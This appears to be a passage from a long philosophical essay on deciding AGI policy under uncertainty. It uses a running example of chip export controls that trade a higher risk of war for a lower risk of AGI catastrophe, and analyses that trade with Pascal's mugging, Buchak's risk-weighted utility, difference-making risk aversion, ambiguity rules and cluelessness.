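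An argument on the EA Forum defends work on such risks by comparing it with voting. One vote almost never decides an election, yet people do not think voters are victims of a Pascal's mugging. The comparison shows that a small chance of making a difference does not by itself make an action unreasonable. But voting is also reasonable because voters know that votes decide elections, know roughly how close a contest is, and give up little by voting. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how chip controls affect the chance of extinction, and the controls could lead to a war.

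The running example's 1 in 1,000 chance is not Pascalian. People wear seat belts on short drives, although the chance that the belt will save a life on that trip is much smaller. The table shows how the case for the policy changes as its effect on AGI risk shrinks.

| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion people | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
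| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | less than 1 | 10,000 |

Counting only people alive today, the policy breaks even at about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of averting the loss if the war stays conventional, and at 1 in 51,000 with the earlier allowance for nuclear escalation. Below these levels, the policy can be justified only by counting future generations too, and the smaller the chance, the more future people must be counted. The worry about fanaticism should begin somewhere in this range, though there is no sharp boundary. A supporter who needs trillions of possible people to justify a one in a trillion chance is asking for the same kind of trust as the mugger.

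Another warning sign is that almost no evidence could change the conclusion. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) argues for research into physics beyond quantum theory, partly because it might lead to a form of future intelligence that is better for people. That benefit depends on several uncertain steps, including that such a theory exists, that it would greatly improve machine learning, and that people could find and exploit it within decades. Even if the paper's probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the research would still be worth supporting, provided that worries about Pascal's mugging do not require a large reduction in its value. Supporters of such an argument therefore have little reason to check whether their probabilities are wrong, even by a factor of a thousand.

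### Dividing a policy into parts

Suppose a government ignores any change in risk smaller than 1 in 100,000, Beckstead and Thomas's illustrative threshold. The policy in the running example consists of 200 export rules that contribute equally to its effects. Together they lower the chance of an AGI catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, well above the threshold. Each rule alone lowers it by 1 in 200,000, so an official who assesses the rules one at a time ignores the benefit of every one.

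The same official does count the danger of war, because each rule raises the chance of war by 0.015 percentage points, or 15 in 100,000, which is above the threshold. That adds 30 expected deaths per rule. The official therefore rejects all 200 rules, although a colleague who considered them together would approve the policy. If the government divided the policy into 10,000 smaller measures, the added chance of war from each would also fall below the threshold, and the official would see neither harm nor benefit in any of them.

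The obvious remedy is to judge the policy as a whole, but it is unclear what the whole should include. Export rules may be part of a larger AI strategy, which may be part of an alliance's plans for the next decade. Wilkinson points to a similar problem for some other theories, under which several choices can each be acceptable separately but unacceptable together.

A government could instead apply its threshold to the probability of the catastrophe itself. A 10 percent risk is far above a threshold of 1 in 100,000, so the government would count every reduction in that risk, and the verdict would no longer depend on how officials divided the policy into separate decisions. But the government would also have to count in full a measure that lowered the risk from 10 percent by one part in 10²⁰, and with enough future lives at stake, even that reduction could justify a war.

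### The same argument against the policy

Nobody can rule out that a war over Taiwan would itself end civilisation. Anyone who counts a tiny chance of saving humanity in favour of the policy must also count a tiny chance that the war would destroy humanity against it.

The policy raises the chance of war by 3 percentage points. If it lowered the chance of an AGI catastrophe by only 1 in a million, and such a war had more than a 1 in 30,000 chance of ending civilisation for good, the policy would make human survival less likely overall. Even someone who shares Scouras's view that nuclear war does not threaten humanity's existence could hardly be confident that the risk is that low for a kind of war that has never happened. With the original reduction of 1 in 1,000, the risk would have to exceed 1 in 30 for the policy to make survival less likely. A risk that high is much easier to doubt, so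 this objection is weaker when the policy's claimed benefit is large.

As the claimed probability of a benefit shrinks, either side can more easily defeat the other's argument with one more unlikely story. A supporter might say that a particular chip rule could prevent a permanent dictatorship, and an opponent that it could start a war in which somebody releases an engineered plague. Evidence can sometimes show which of two risks is larger when both are around 1 in 1,000, but hardly ever when both are around 1 in 10²⁰, so a fanatic who takes such numbers seriously may not know which policy to choose.

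## How aversion to risk can support either choice

Whether a cautious government should adopt the policy in the running example depends on what it is cautious about. If it worries about how badly its own decision could turn out, it has reason to reject the policy, as many people would expect, because the policy makes a war more likely and will probably do nothing about AGI. But if it worries about how badly things could go for the world, it has reason to adopt the policy, since extinction would be far worse than the war.

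### Two reasons to refuse a gamble

Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than an even chance of $2.1 million. The usual explanation is that a second million would improve their lives less than the first, which economists call diminishing marginal value. Someone with this preference can still be maximising expected value, if they measure value by what the money is worth to them rather than in dollars.

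Lives saved don't lose value in this way, and even if they did, the policy's expected benefit would still exceed its expected harm. Suppose the badness of a disaster grew only with the square root of the number of deaths. Extinction would kill 40,000 times as many people as the war, so it would be 200 times as bad. The benefit of lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would still be nearly seven times the harm of raising the chance of war by 3 points.

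People can also refuse a gamble when every extra unit is worth the same to them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, yet it seems reasonable for her to choose the first because she cares more about how her day goes if things turn out badly.

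### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, calls this attitude risk avoidance and argues that it can be rational. Under her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, a person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. "Utility" is how good an outcome is.

To apply the rule, list the outcomes from worst to best and start with the utility of the worst. For each better outcome, take the improvement over the one below it, multiply that by a weight, and add the result. The weight depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In symbols, if *x*₁ is the worst outcome and *x*ₙ the best,

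REU = *u*(*x*₁) + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ *r*(probability of at least *x*ₖ) × [*u*(*x*ₖ) − *u*(*x*ₖ₋₁)].

The function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. It leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged and never falls as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an 80 percent chance of an improvement counts as 64 percent and a 40 percent chance as 16 percent, so unlikely improvements lose the largest share of their weight.

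Buchak's own example is a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent. Its expected utility is 4. Someone who squares the probabilities starts with the guaranteed 2, adds 0.8² × 1 for the chance of at least warm weather and 0.4² × 3 for the chance of hot weather, and gets 3.12. By the same method, Sheila's gamble is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, below the certain 49.

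The best-known evidence that people think this way comes from choices the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) presents them as lotteries with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
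| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People typically prefer B to A, but C to D. Expected utility theory can't accommodate both preferences, however the money is valued. Let $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth *v*. Preferring B to A requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10*v*, so *v* must be below 1.1. Preferring C to D requires 0.10*v* > 0.11, so *v* must be above 1.1. Diminishing marginal value can't explain both preferences, because it only changes *v*.

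Buchak's rule allows both. If *v* is 2 and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the scores are:

- A: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- B: 1
- C: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02
- D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

Defenders of expected utility sometimes reply that losing a sure million would bring bitter regret, which they count as part of the outcome of A. That may explain many people's choices, but it gives no reason to think someone who feels no regret must be neutral about risk.

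A stronger objection is that Buchak's rule can lead to a worse result over several choices. In Pettigrew (2022), *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Sheila also has to plan a second trip, on which the risky reserve has 100 new species if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. Choosing the safe reserve both times gets her 98 species, while choosing the risky one both times would get her 100 for certain. Pettigrew replies that if she knows both choices are coming, she can plan them together, and the rule then favours choosing the risky reserve both times. This is a good reply for Sheila, but it is less reassuring for a government whose departments decide separately on chip controls, research funding and arms sales.

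### Caution about how the world turns out

Buchak's rule requires the full probability of each outcome, not just how much the policy changes it. Suppose that war and AGI catastrophe each have a 5 percent chance without the policy, and that they never happen together. The policy raises the chance of war to 8 percent and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.9 percent. Utilities are measured in millions of deaths.

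| Outcome | Utility | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI catastrophe | −8,000 | 5% | 4.9% |
| War | −0.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Neither | 0 | 90% | 87.1% |

The expected values are

without the policy: 0.05 × −8,000 + 0.05 × −0.2 = −400.0;

with the policy: 0.049 × −8,000 + 0.08 × −0.2 = −392.0.

The risk-weighted calculation starts with the catastrophe. Moving from catastrophe to war is an improvement of 7,999.8, and moving from war to neither is an improvement of 0.2. Without the policy, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95 percent and the chance of avoiding both disasters is 90 percent, so with *r*(*p*) = *p*² the score is

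−8,000 + 0.95² × 7,999.8 + 0.90² × 0.2 = −8,000 + 7,219.8 + 0.2 = −780.0.

With the policy, those chances are 95.1 and 87.1 percent:

−8,000 + 0.951² × 7,999.8 + 0.871² × 0.2 = −8,000 + 7,235.0 + 0.2 = −764.8.

The policy's advantage grows from 8.0 to 15.2. This kind of caution favours accepting the higher risk of war, because it gives extra weight to the worst outcome, which the policy makes less likely.

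More caution would widen the gap. Mogensen reports Buchak's view that caring about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half is reasonable but close to the limit. Squaring the probabilities gives the worse half three times the weight. Raising them to a power of about 2.6 would give it five times the weight and make the policy's advantage about 19.

This makes the policy only slightly easier to justify. Squaring the probabilities nearly doubles the weight of the catastrophe, but it also increases the weight of the added war risk by more than three quarters. The reduction in AGI risk needed for the policy to break even therefore drops only from 7.5 in 10 million under expected value to 7.0 in 10 million. Someone who doubts that the policy reduces AGI risk at all has no more reason to support it after adopting Buchak's rule.

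### Caution about the difference one makes

Officials might worry less about how the world turns out than about the effect of their own decision. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this difference-making risk aversion. Someone with this attitude compares each option with doing nothing and prefers a fairly sure improvement to a gamble that would improve things slightly more on average.

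The attitude is common among donors to charity. Greaves and colleagues imagine a donor, Evie, who has $1,000 to give and thinks work to prevent human extinction has the highest expected value. But her money will almost certainly do next to nothing there, so she may prefer to fund health care in poor countries. Greaves told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that people who want to be sure of making some difference should avoid work on preventing extinction, because the chance that one person's contribution decides the outcome is minuscule. She added that wanting this assurance is not what people normally mean by risk aversion. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* examines what several kinds of risk aversion imply for such choices, as part of a project on alternatives to maximising expected value.

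In the running example, the policy has a 3 percent chance of causing a war that would not otherwise have happened, which makes a difference of −0.2. It has a 0.1 percent chance of averting a catastrophe, a difference of +8,000. In the other 96.9 percent of cases it makes no difference. The chance of doing no harm is 97 percent, so the risk-weighted score is

−0.2 + 0.97² × 0.2 + 0.001² × 8,000 = −0.2 + 0.18818 + 0.008 = −0.00382.

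Doing nothing scores 0, so the policy narrowly loses and the government should reject it. Only the starting point has changed. The probabilities, the deaths and the function *r* are the same as before. When the government looked at the whole world, the catastrophe was the worst outcome and had extra weight. Now the worst outcome is a war that the government caused, and averting the catastrophe is an unlikely benefit, whose weight falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

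Small changes would reverse the rejection. The policy would pass if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by slightly more than 0.12 points instead of 0.1, or if the government raised probabilities to the power of 1.9 instead of 2. But 0.12 points is more than 1,600 times the reduction that expected value requires. With the earlier allowance for nuclear escalation, the score falls to −0.30, and the policy would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.62 points to pass. Difference-making caution is therefore a serious obstacle to AGI policies that make war more likely, unless they greatly reduce AGI risk.

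### Whether this kind of caution is benevolent

Greaves and colleagues object that difference-making risk aversion can lead people to choose what is plainly worse for the world. They illustrate this with a coin toss. The numbers measure how good the world will be, and one unknown in their example is set to 22 here.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 |

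In this example, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, unless someone acts. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails. Someone who squares the probabilities of making a difference scores A at 10 and B at 0.5² × 22 = 5.5, and chooses A. They would still choose A if B added 39 on tails. But A gives the world an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of being worth 10 or 22. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and anyone who cared only about how good the world ends up would choose B.

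AGI policy could produce a similar case. The running example assumes that the policy only prevents catastrophes, but racing might prevent some and cause others. Suppose it has a 1.1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that a careless rival would have caused, and a 1 percent chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened. The overall chance of catastrophe still falls from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, so the world's prospects and both scores for the world are the same as in the running example. But the difference-making score falls from −0.004 to about −158, because the government might now be responsible for extinction.

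When several agents are each cautious, they can also bring about a result that is worse by their own standards. In another example from the paper, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives at some small cost, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risks are linked so that if both choose the risky project, exactly one succeeds. Each prefers the safe project, to be sure of saving someone. Together they save four lives and incur the cost twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have been certain to save four lives at no cost. Two allied governments could make the same mistake if they knew that exactly one of two approaches to AI safety would work and each declined to fund one of them.

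The attitude also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept such a baseline for the sake of argument, but for a government it can decide the matter. If the policy is already in force, the choice is whether to repeal it. Repeal would have a 3 percent chance of preventing a war and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives

−8,000 + 0.999² × 8,000 + 0.03² × 0.2 = −16.0.

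A government without the policy should refuse to adopt it, and a government that already has it should refuse far more firmly to give it up, even if both face the same dangers.

A later essay, *Better difference-making views*, proposes several repairs. One sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so it no longer matters which outcome occurs in which state of the world. This gives racing the same score of about −0.003 whether the policy only prevents catastrophes or also causes some. Another repair stops treating inaction as the only baseline, which would address the problem about repeal. Someone who accepts enough of these repairs may end up caring about little besides how the world turns out.

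Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with this attitude partly want their own lives to be meaningful, and call the result a "semi-egoistic halfway house". This is persuasive about a donor who would rather be sure of having saved somebody, but less so about a minister who doesn't want to start a war, because the minister may be thinking of the people who would die in it. Greaves and colleagues leave open whether moral reasons other than benevolence could matter. But a duty not to cause deaths would need its own defence, and it wouldn't explain why the minister should also avoid projects whose only risk is having no effect.

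People could also defend the attitude as a practical shortcut by arguing that they usually know more about what their own actions change than about how the whole world will go. That argument is plausible for bed nets, where trials have measured the effect, but not for chip rules.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew considers what happens if a long future could be worse than extinction, which has so far been treated as the worst outcome. He compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. In each case, the chances of all the other futures change by the same proportion.

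He measures utility in years of extraordinarily good human life. In the best future, 10 billion people live such lives for a billion years, for a total of 10¹⁹ years. In the worst, the same number live in misery for just as long, perhaps enslaved to a small oligarchy. The last column of the table uses Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵, which is less risk-averse than squaring *p*.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Risk-weighted share |
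|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected utility. A happy future is a hundred times more likely than a miserable one, so a donation that makes survival more likely adds about a billion good years on average. After risk weighting, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one, so making survival more likely does more harm than good. The ranking becomes the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

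This requires only moderate caution, about as much as Sheila would need to prefer 35 species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the way utilitarians value the future, and he stays neutral on whether they are right. He also gives a version of the argument meant to apply to people who aren't cautious themselves. That version depends on whose attitude to risk should count when a choice affects everyone.

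Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the chance of extinction. It depends more on the happy future's value and on that future being very unlikely. For a cautious person who raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, the result reverses if the happy future is worth more than about 2.5 times his figure, perhaps because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. The same person would also support the Happy Future Fund if the happy future had a 1 in 1,000 chance and the miserable one stayed a hundred times less likely. Someone who squares probabilities would do so once the happy future's chance rose above about 1 percent. Many people who expect AGI within decades probably think a very good future is likelier than that, so Pettigrew's argument gives them much less reason to welcome extinction.

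Risk avoidance does weaken one defence of racing, which is that a small chance of AGI bringing enormous abundance justifies accepting a risk of war. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, someone who squares probabilities counts it as 1 in a million. Risk avoidance strengthens the case for policies that prevent disasters and weakens the case for policies whose main attraction is an unlikely utopia.

### The reply in The Monist

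*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024), a reply to Pettigrew's paper in the same issue of *The Monist*, argues that even a very cautious person should not try to hasten extinction. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a good or middling future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

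They also doubt that anyone could cause a peaceful extinction. Humanity is unlikely to die out voluntarily, so people who wanted extinction would have to rely on something like a great-power war or reckless AI development. Either might not kill everyone, and could leave the survivors worse off. A war would make international co-operation harder, and advanced AI might take power from people without killing them. This seems right, and it applies to real AGI policies as well as Pettigrew's imaginary charities.

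Their last argument, about Buchak's rule itself, uses an example of two planets whose civilisations will share the same fate. There is a 30 percent chance that both become dystopias and a 70 percent chance that both become utopias. A planet is worth −100 in dystopia, 100 in utopia and 0 if its civilisation is extinct. Someone who applies the rule by squaring the probability of the better outcome scores each planet's gamble at −2 and so prefers extinction. Humanity can end itself now, or wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there too. There is a 50 percent chance that this will prove possible.

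Under the rule, going extinct now scores −2 and waiting for the power to stop the gamble on the second planet scores −15.5, even though waiting should be good if the gamble is bad. Waiting scores worse because it adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, that takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is enough reason to abandon the rule. It is at least a reason for a government not to rely on the rule alone when deciding whether to wait for better ways of controlling AI, because the rule can penalise an option for giving people more power to prevent a disaster.

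### If lasting tyranny is worse than extinction

Pettigrew's miserable future resembles one of the AGI catastrophes that governments fear, the lasting domination of the world by one state or group. Most people would probably think extinction worse than such domination. But a tyranny that used AI to stay in power might make billions of people miserable for a very long time, and some people would think that worse than extinction.

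The ranking can reverse the verdict on a policy. Suppose that in the running example, lasting tyranny has a 1 percent chance without the policy, and a war would raise this by 2 percentage points. A wartime government might, for instance, keep its emergency powers and use AI to enforce them. The policy makes war 3 points more likely, so it raises the chance of tyranny by 0.06 points. It still lowers the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. The table gives the scores using squared probabilities, with expected values in brackets.

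| How bad lasting tyranny is | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as extinction | −855.6 (−440.0) | −845.0 (−434.4) |
| Twice as bad as extinction | −1,090.4 (−560.0) | −1,093.9 (−561.6) |

The cautious choice is to adopt the policy if tyranny is half as bad as extinction, and to reject it if tyranny is twice as bad. Maximizing expected value leads to the same choices, so the reversal comes from which outcome is ranked as worse. In each case, risk weighting roughly doubles the margin between the better option and the other.

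Other assumptions could make racing look like the cautious choice. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would bring permanent tyranny, and that tyranny is the worst outcome, might support an American race even if it made extinction somewhat more likely. But people who agree that tyranny is the worst outcome can still disagree about who is likely to impose it, since an American project would also give very few people control of AGI.

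How long the tyranny would last matters too. Pettigrew's miserable future goes on for a billion years, whereas an oppressive government that fell after two centuries would leave its subjects' descendants free to build something better. A government that fears permanent tyranny more than extinction can also reduce that danger directly, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh advise, for example by giving courts and legislatures real power over whoever controls its own AGI. Doing so should not make a war over Taiwan more likely.

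## What to do when the probabilities themselves may be wrong

Nobody has measured how much the policy in the running example would change the chance of war or of an AGI catastrophe. The 3 points and the 0.1 point are guesses, and the arguments behind them could be mistaken. Even Buchak's rule, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, assumes the decision-maker knows the probabilities.

### Doubt about the argument

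An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really calculating how likely it is if the expert's own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for mistakes. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe would happen if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic, since one study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all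 journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a speaker at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in such a calculation is far greater than that.

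Doubt pushes a very low estimate up, because there is almost no room below it. But a policy's effect on AGI risk can be positive or negative, so doubt can push it either way. Suppose the strategic argument for the policy has a 50 percent chance of being right, in which case the policy lowers the chance of an AGI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the argument is wrong, perhaps because the policy provokes China into racing, it raises the chance by 0.08 points. The expected reduction is

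0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.01 point.

The expected benefit has fallen from 8 million lives to 800,000, which is still about five times the expected war deaths, including those from nuclear escalation. But if the policy would raise the risk by 0.12 points when the argument is wrong, it raises the risk by 0.01 point on average. That adds 800,000 expected deaths to those from the war.

An even chance of being right may sound harsh for an argument that many intelligent people accept. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Here the theory might be that states seek a decisive advantage from AGI, and the model might be a chain of steps from an American lead to better safety. If the theory has an 80 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 65 percent chance given the theory, and the calculations a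 96 percent chance of being correct, the whole argument has a

0.80 × 0.65 × 0.96 = 50 percent

chance of being sound. Calculation errors are commoner than people expect. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in real use, and Bostrom's sum about 10⁵² future lives contained one too.

A second, independent argument for the policy would help. If it also had a 50 percent chance of being sound, the chance that both were flawed would be 25 percent, and the expected reduction would rise to 0.055 points. But the main arguments for racing share several assumptions, such as that a rival will race whatever America does. If that assumption is false, all of those arguments fail.

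### Why the best-looking policy tends to disappoint

Governments compare several policies and choose the one that seems to do the most good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that the estimate for the chosen policy will tend to be too high, even if none of the estimates was biased. A policy can rank first because it is good, because its estimate happened to be too high, or both.

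*Optimizer's curse*, an online introduction to the idea, quotes an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero and an analyst estimates each with a typical error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. If analysts estimated the effects of three useless AGI policies with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, the one that looked best would, on average, appear to lower the risk by about 0.085 points. That would be reported to ministers as 6.8 million expected lives saved, nearly the benefit in the running example.

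The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures. A policy that is much better than the others can rank first without an error in its favor. The true values of actual AGI policies probably differ by less than the errors in their estimates.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a judgement about how large such effects usually are, made before seeing the estimate. Suppose the effects of policies like this one average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.02 points, so that about two thirds of them change the risk by less than 0.02 points in either direction. The estimate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1. If both spreads follow the usual bell curve, the corrected effect is

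0.1 × 0.02² ÷ (0.02² + 0.1²) = about 0.004 points.

The correction removes 96 percent of the benefit. The remainder is still about 300,000 expected lives saved, which is 50 times the expected deaths from a conventional war and roughly twice the toll with nuclear escalation.

Noise of this kind weakens the case for the policy without reversing it, because the prior was neutral about whether such policies raise or lower the risk. Someone who instead thought that such policies raised the risk by 0.01 points on average would estimate, after the correction, that this one raises it by about 0.006 points, or roughly 460,000 expected deaths.

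Companies that run many experiments can use past results to choose a prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a correction of this general type reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and on real data from Meta. Governments have no comparable record of AGI policies and their observed effects on human survival, so their prior has to come from judgement. The example shows that a shift of 0.01 points in that judgement can change the decision.

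### Planning for the worst plausible probability

Both corrections produce a single number, but some decision theorists think the evidence is often too poor to support one. They distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not.

The standard illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, which Mogensen (2019) uses in *Maximal cluelessness* to compare decision rules. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. No single probability for black fits both choices. These people dislike betting on unknown odds, which is called ambiguity aversion.

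In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a rule for such choices, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution, and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. In Ellsberg's urn the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds, so the rule treats a bet on black as worthless and a bet on red as a one in three chance of winning.

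Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions chooses as if by the maxmin rule. The distinctive condition is that hedging between two equally attractive bets is never worse than taking either one. For example, someone who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow should be at least as happy to let a coin decide between them. The coin turns the unknown odds into a known one-in-three chance of winning.

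To apply the rule to the running example, suppose a government takes two theories seriously. The percentages are the chance of an AGI catastrophe.

| Theory | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will race whatever happens | 10% | 9.9% |
| American racing would provoke the rival | 5% | 5.08% |

The worst case is a 10 percent risk without the policy and 9.9 percent with it, so the government should adopt the policy. The added war deaths are far too few to change this. The government should still adopt it if, under the second theory, provoking the rival raised the risk from 5 to 9 percent, although the policy would then do 40 times as much harm under that theory as good under the first. But if the risk under the second theory were 12 percent without the policy and 12.08 percent with it, the government should reject the policy. The choice always depends on the theory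 with the highest risk, however little the policy changes the risk under that theory.

Maxmin therefore always gives an answer, but it doesn't determine which distributions belong in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem recovers the set from the choices a person already makes, so it can't help a minister who hasn't chosen yet. Mogensen also objects that rationality may permit such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it, and that in some sequences of choices the rule can oblige people to pay to avoid free information. That would be a serious defect for a government that needs to find out what Beijing intends.

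### When the plausible probabilities disagree

A more permissive rule, maximality, also uses a set of probability distributions. One option is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every distribution in the set. An option is permissible unless some alternative is better in this sense.

The size of the policy's benefit hardly matters under this rule. If every plausible estimate is that the policy lowers AGI risk by between 0.001 and 0.1 points, adopting it is better even at the bottom of the range, because a reduction of only 0.000075 points is enough to outweigh the 6,000 deaths. But if the estimates range from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 0.08, neither choice is better under the rule, and the government may adopt the policy or not.

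*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines this test with maxmin in one model. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every distribution, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected result is at least as good as the alternative's. A government could use the first test where it gives an answer and the second everywhere else. Nearly every choice in AGI policy would need the second test, so the result would again depend on the most pessimistic theory.

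Maximality can also permit odd compromises. Suppose a full racing programme would save 10 million expected lives if the rival is going to race anyway and none otherwise, and restraint would do the reverse. A half-hearted programme would save 4 million either way. It is never the best choice, because whatever the odds, either racing or restraint saves at least 5 million expected lives. But neither beats it on every probability distribution, so maximality permits it. A stricter alternative, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits only options that come out best on at least one distribution, so it would forbid the compromise. He hesitates to prefer this rule because it also forbids the choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's urn problem.

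The philosopher Adam Elga found another difficulty, which Mogensen also discusses. Suppose one bet pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet reverses these outcomes. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But if the claim's probability could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, maximality permits refusing each bet when it is offered, and so giving up the sure $5. A finance ministry could make the same mistake by refusing to fund safety research that is useful only if there is a race, and then a negotiating team that is useful only if there isn't, even though funding both would have guaranteed a net gain.

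### Cluelessness

The consequences of an act continue indefinitely, and nobody can foresee most of them. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, asks whether this leaves people with no idea what to do. Someone who helps an old lady across the road changes the movements of many strangers by a few seconds, and so changes which children they conceive. A descendant of one of those children could be a dictator, but so could a descendant of the children conceived if the person refuses to help, and there is no reason to think either more likely. The unforeseeable effects probably won't cancel out in fact, but they cancel in expectation, so the person can decide based on the foreseeable ones. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

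Hilary Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are real reasons to expect large indirect effects in each direction and no agreed way to weigh them. One of her examples is a government deciding whether to go to war. AGI policy is another case, since an American lead might buy time for safety work, but the effort to get it might make China hurry. These claims concern different governments and rest on different evidence, so an analyst can't assume by symmetry that the two effects cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

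Greaves examines what people should do if their probabilities are imprecise in such cases. On one view, an act is permissible if no alternative is better on every distribution, so they may choose arbitrarily. On another, an act must be at least as good as every alternative on every distribution, so nothing they can do is permissible. She finds a third view most promising, on which there is no fact of the matter about whether the act is permissible. This may explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but a minister must still decide whether to sign the order. As Greaves also points out, people choose careers and governments set taxes under much the same conditions without becoming paralysed, and they may be right not to be.

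Mogensen extends the worry to charity. Saving a child from malaria seems plainly better than paying for a sick child's day out as a superhero, and he is inclined to think it is, but he admits he can't find a decision theory that supports this without understating the uncertainty about its wider effects. Saving lives may affect population, growth and the environment, and so change the chance of human extinction very slightly in an unknown direction. If trillions of future lives count, that change could outweigh the child's life.

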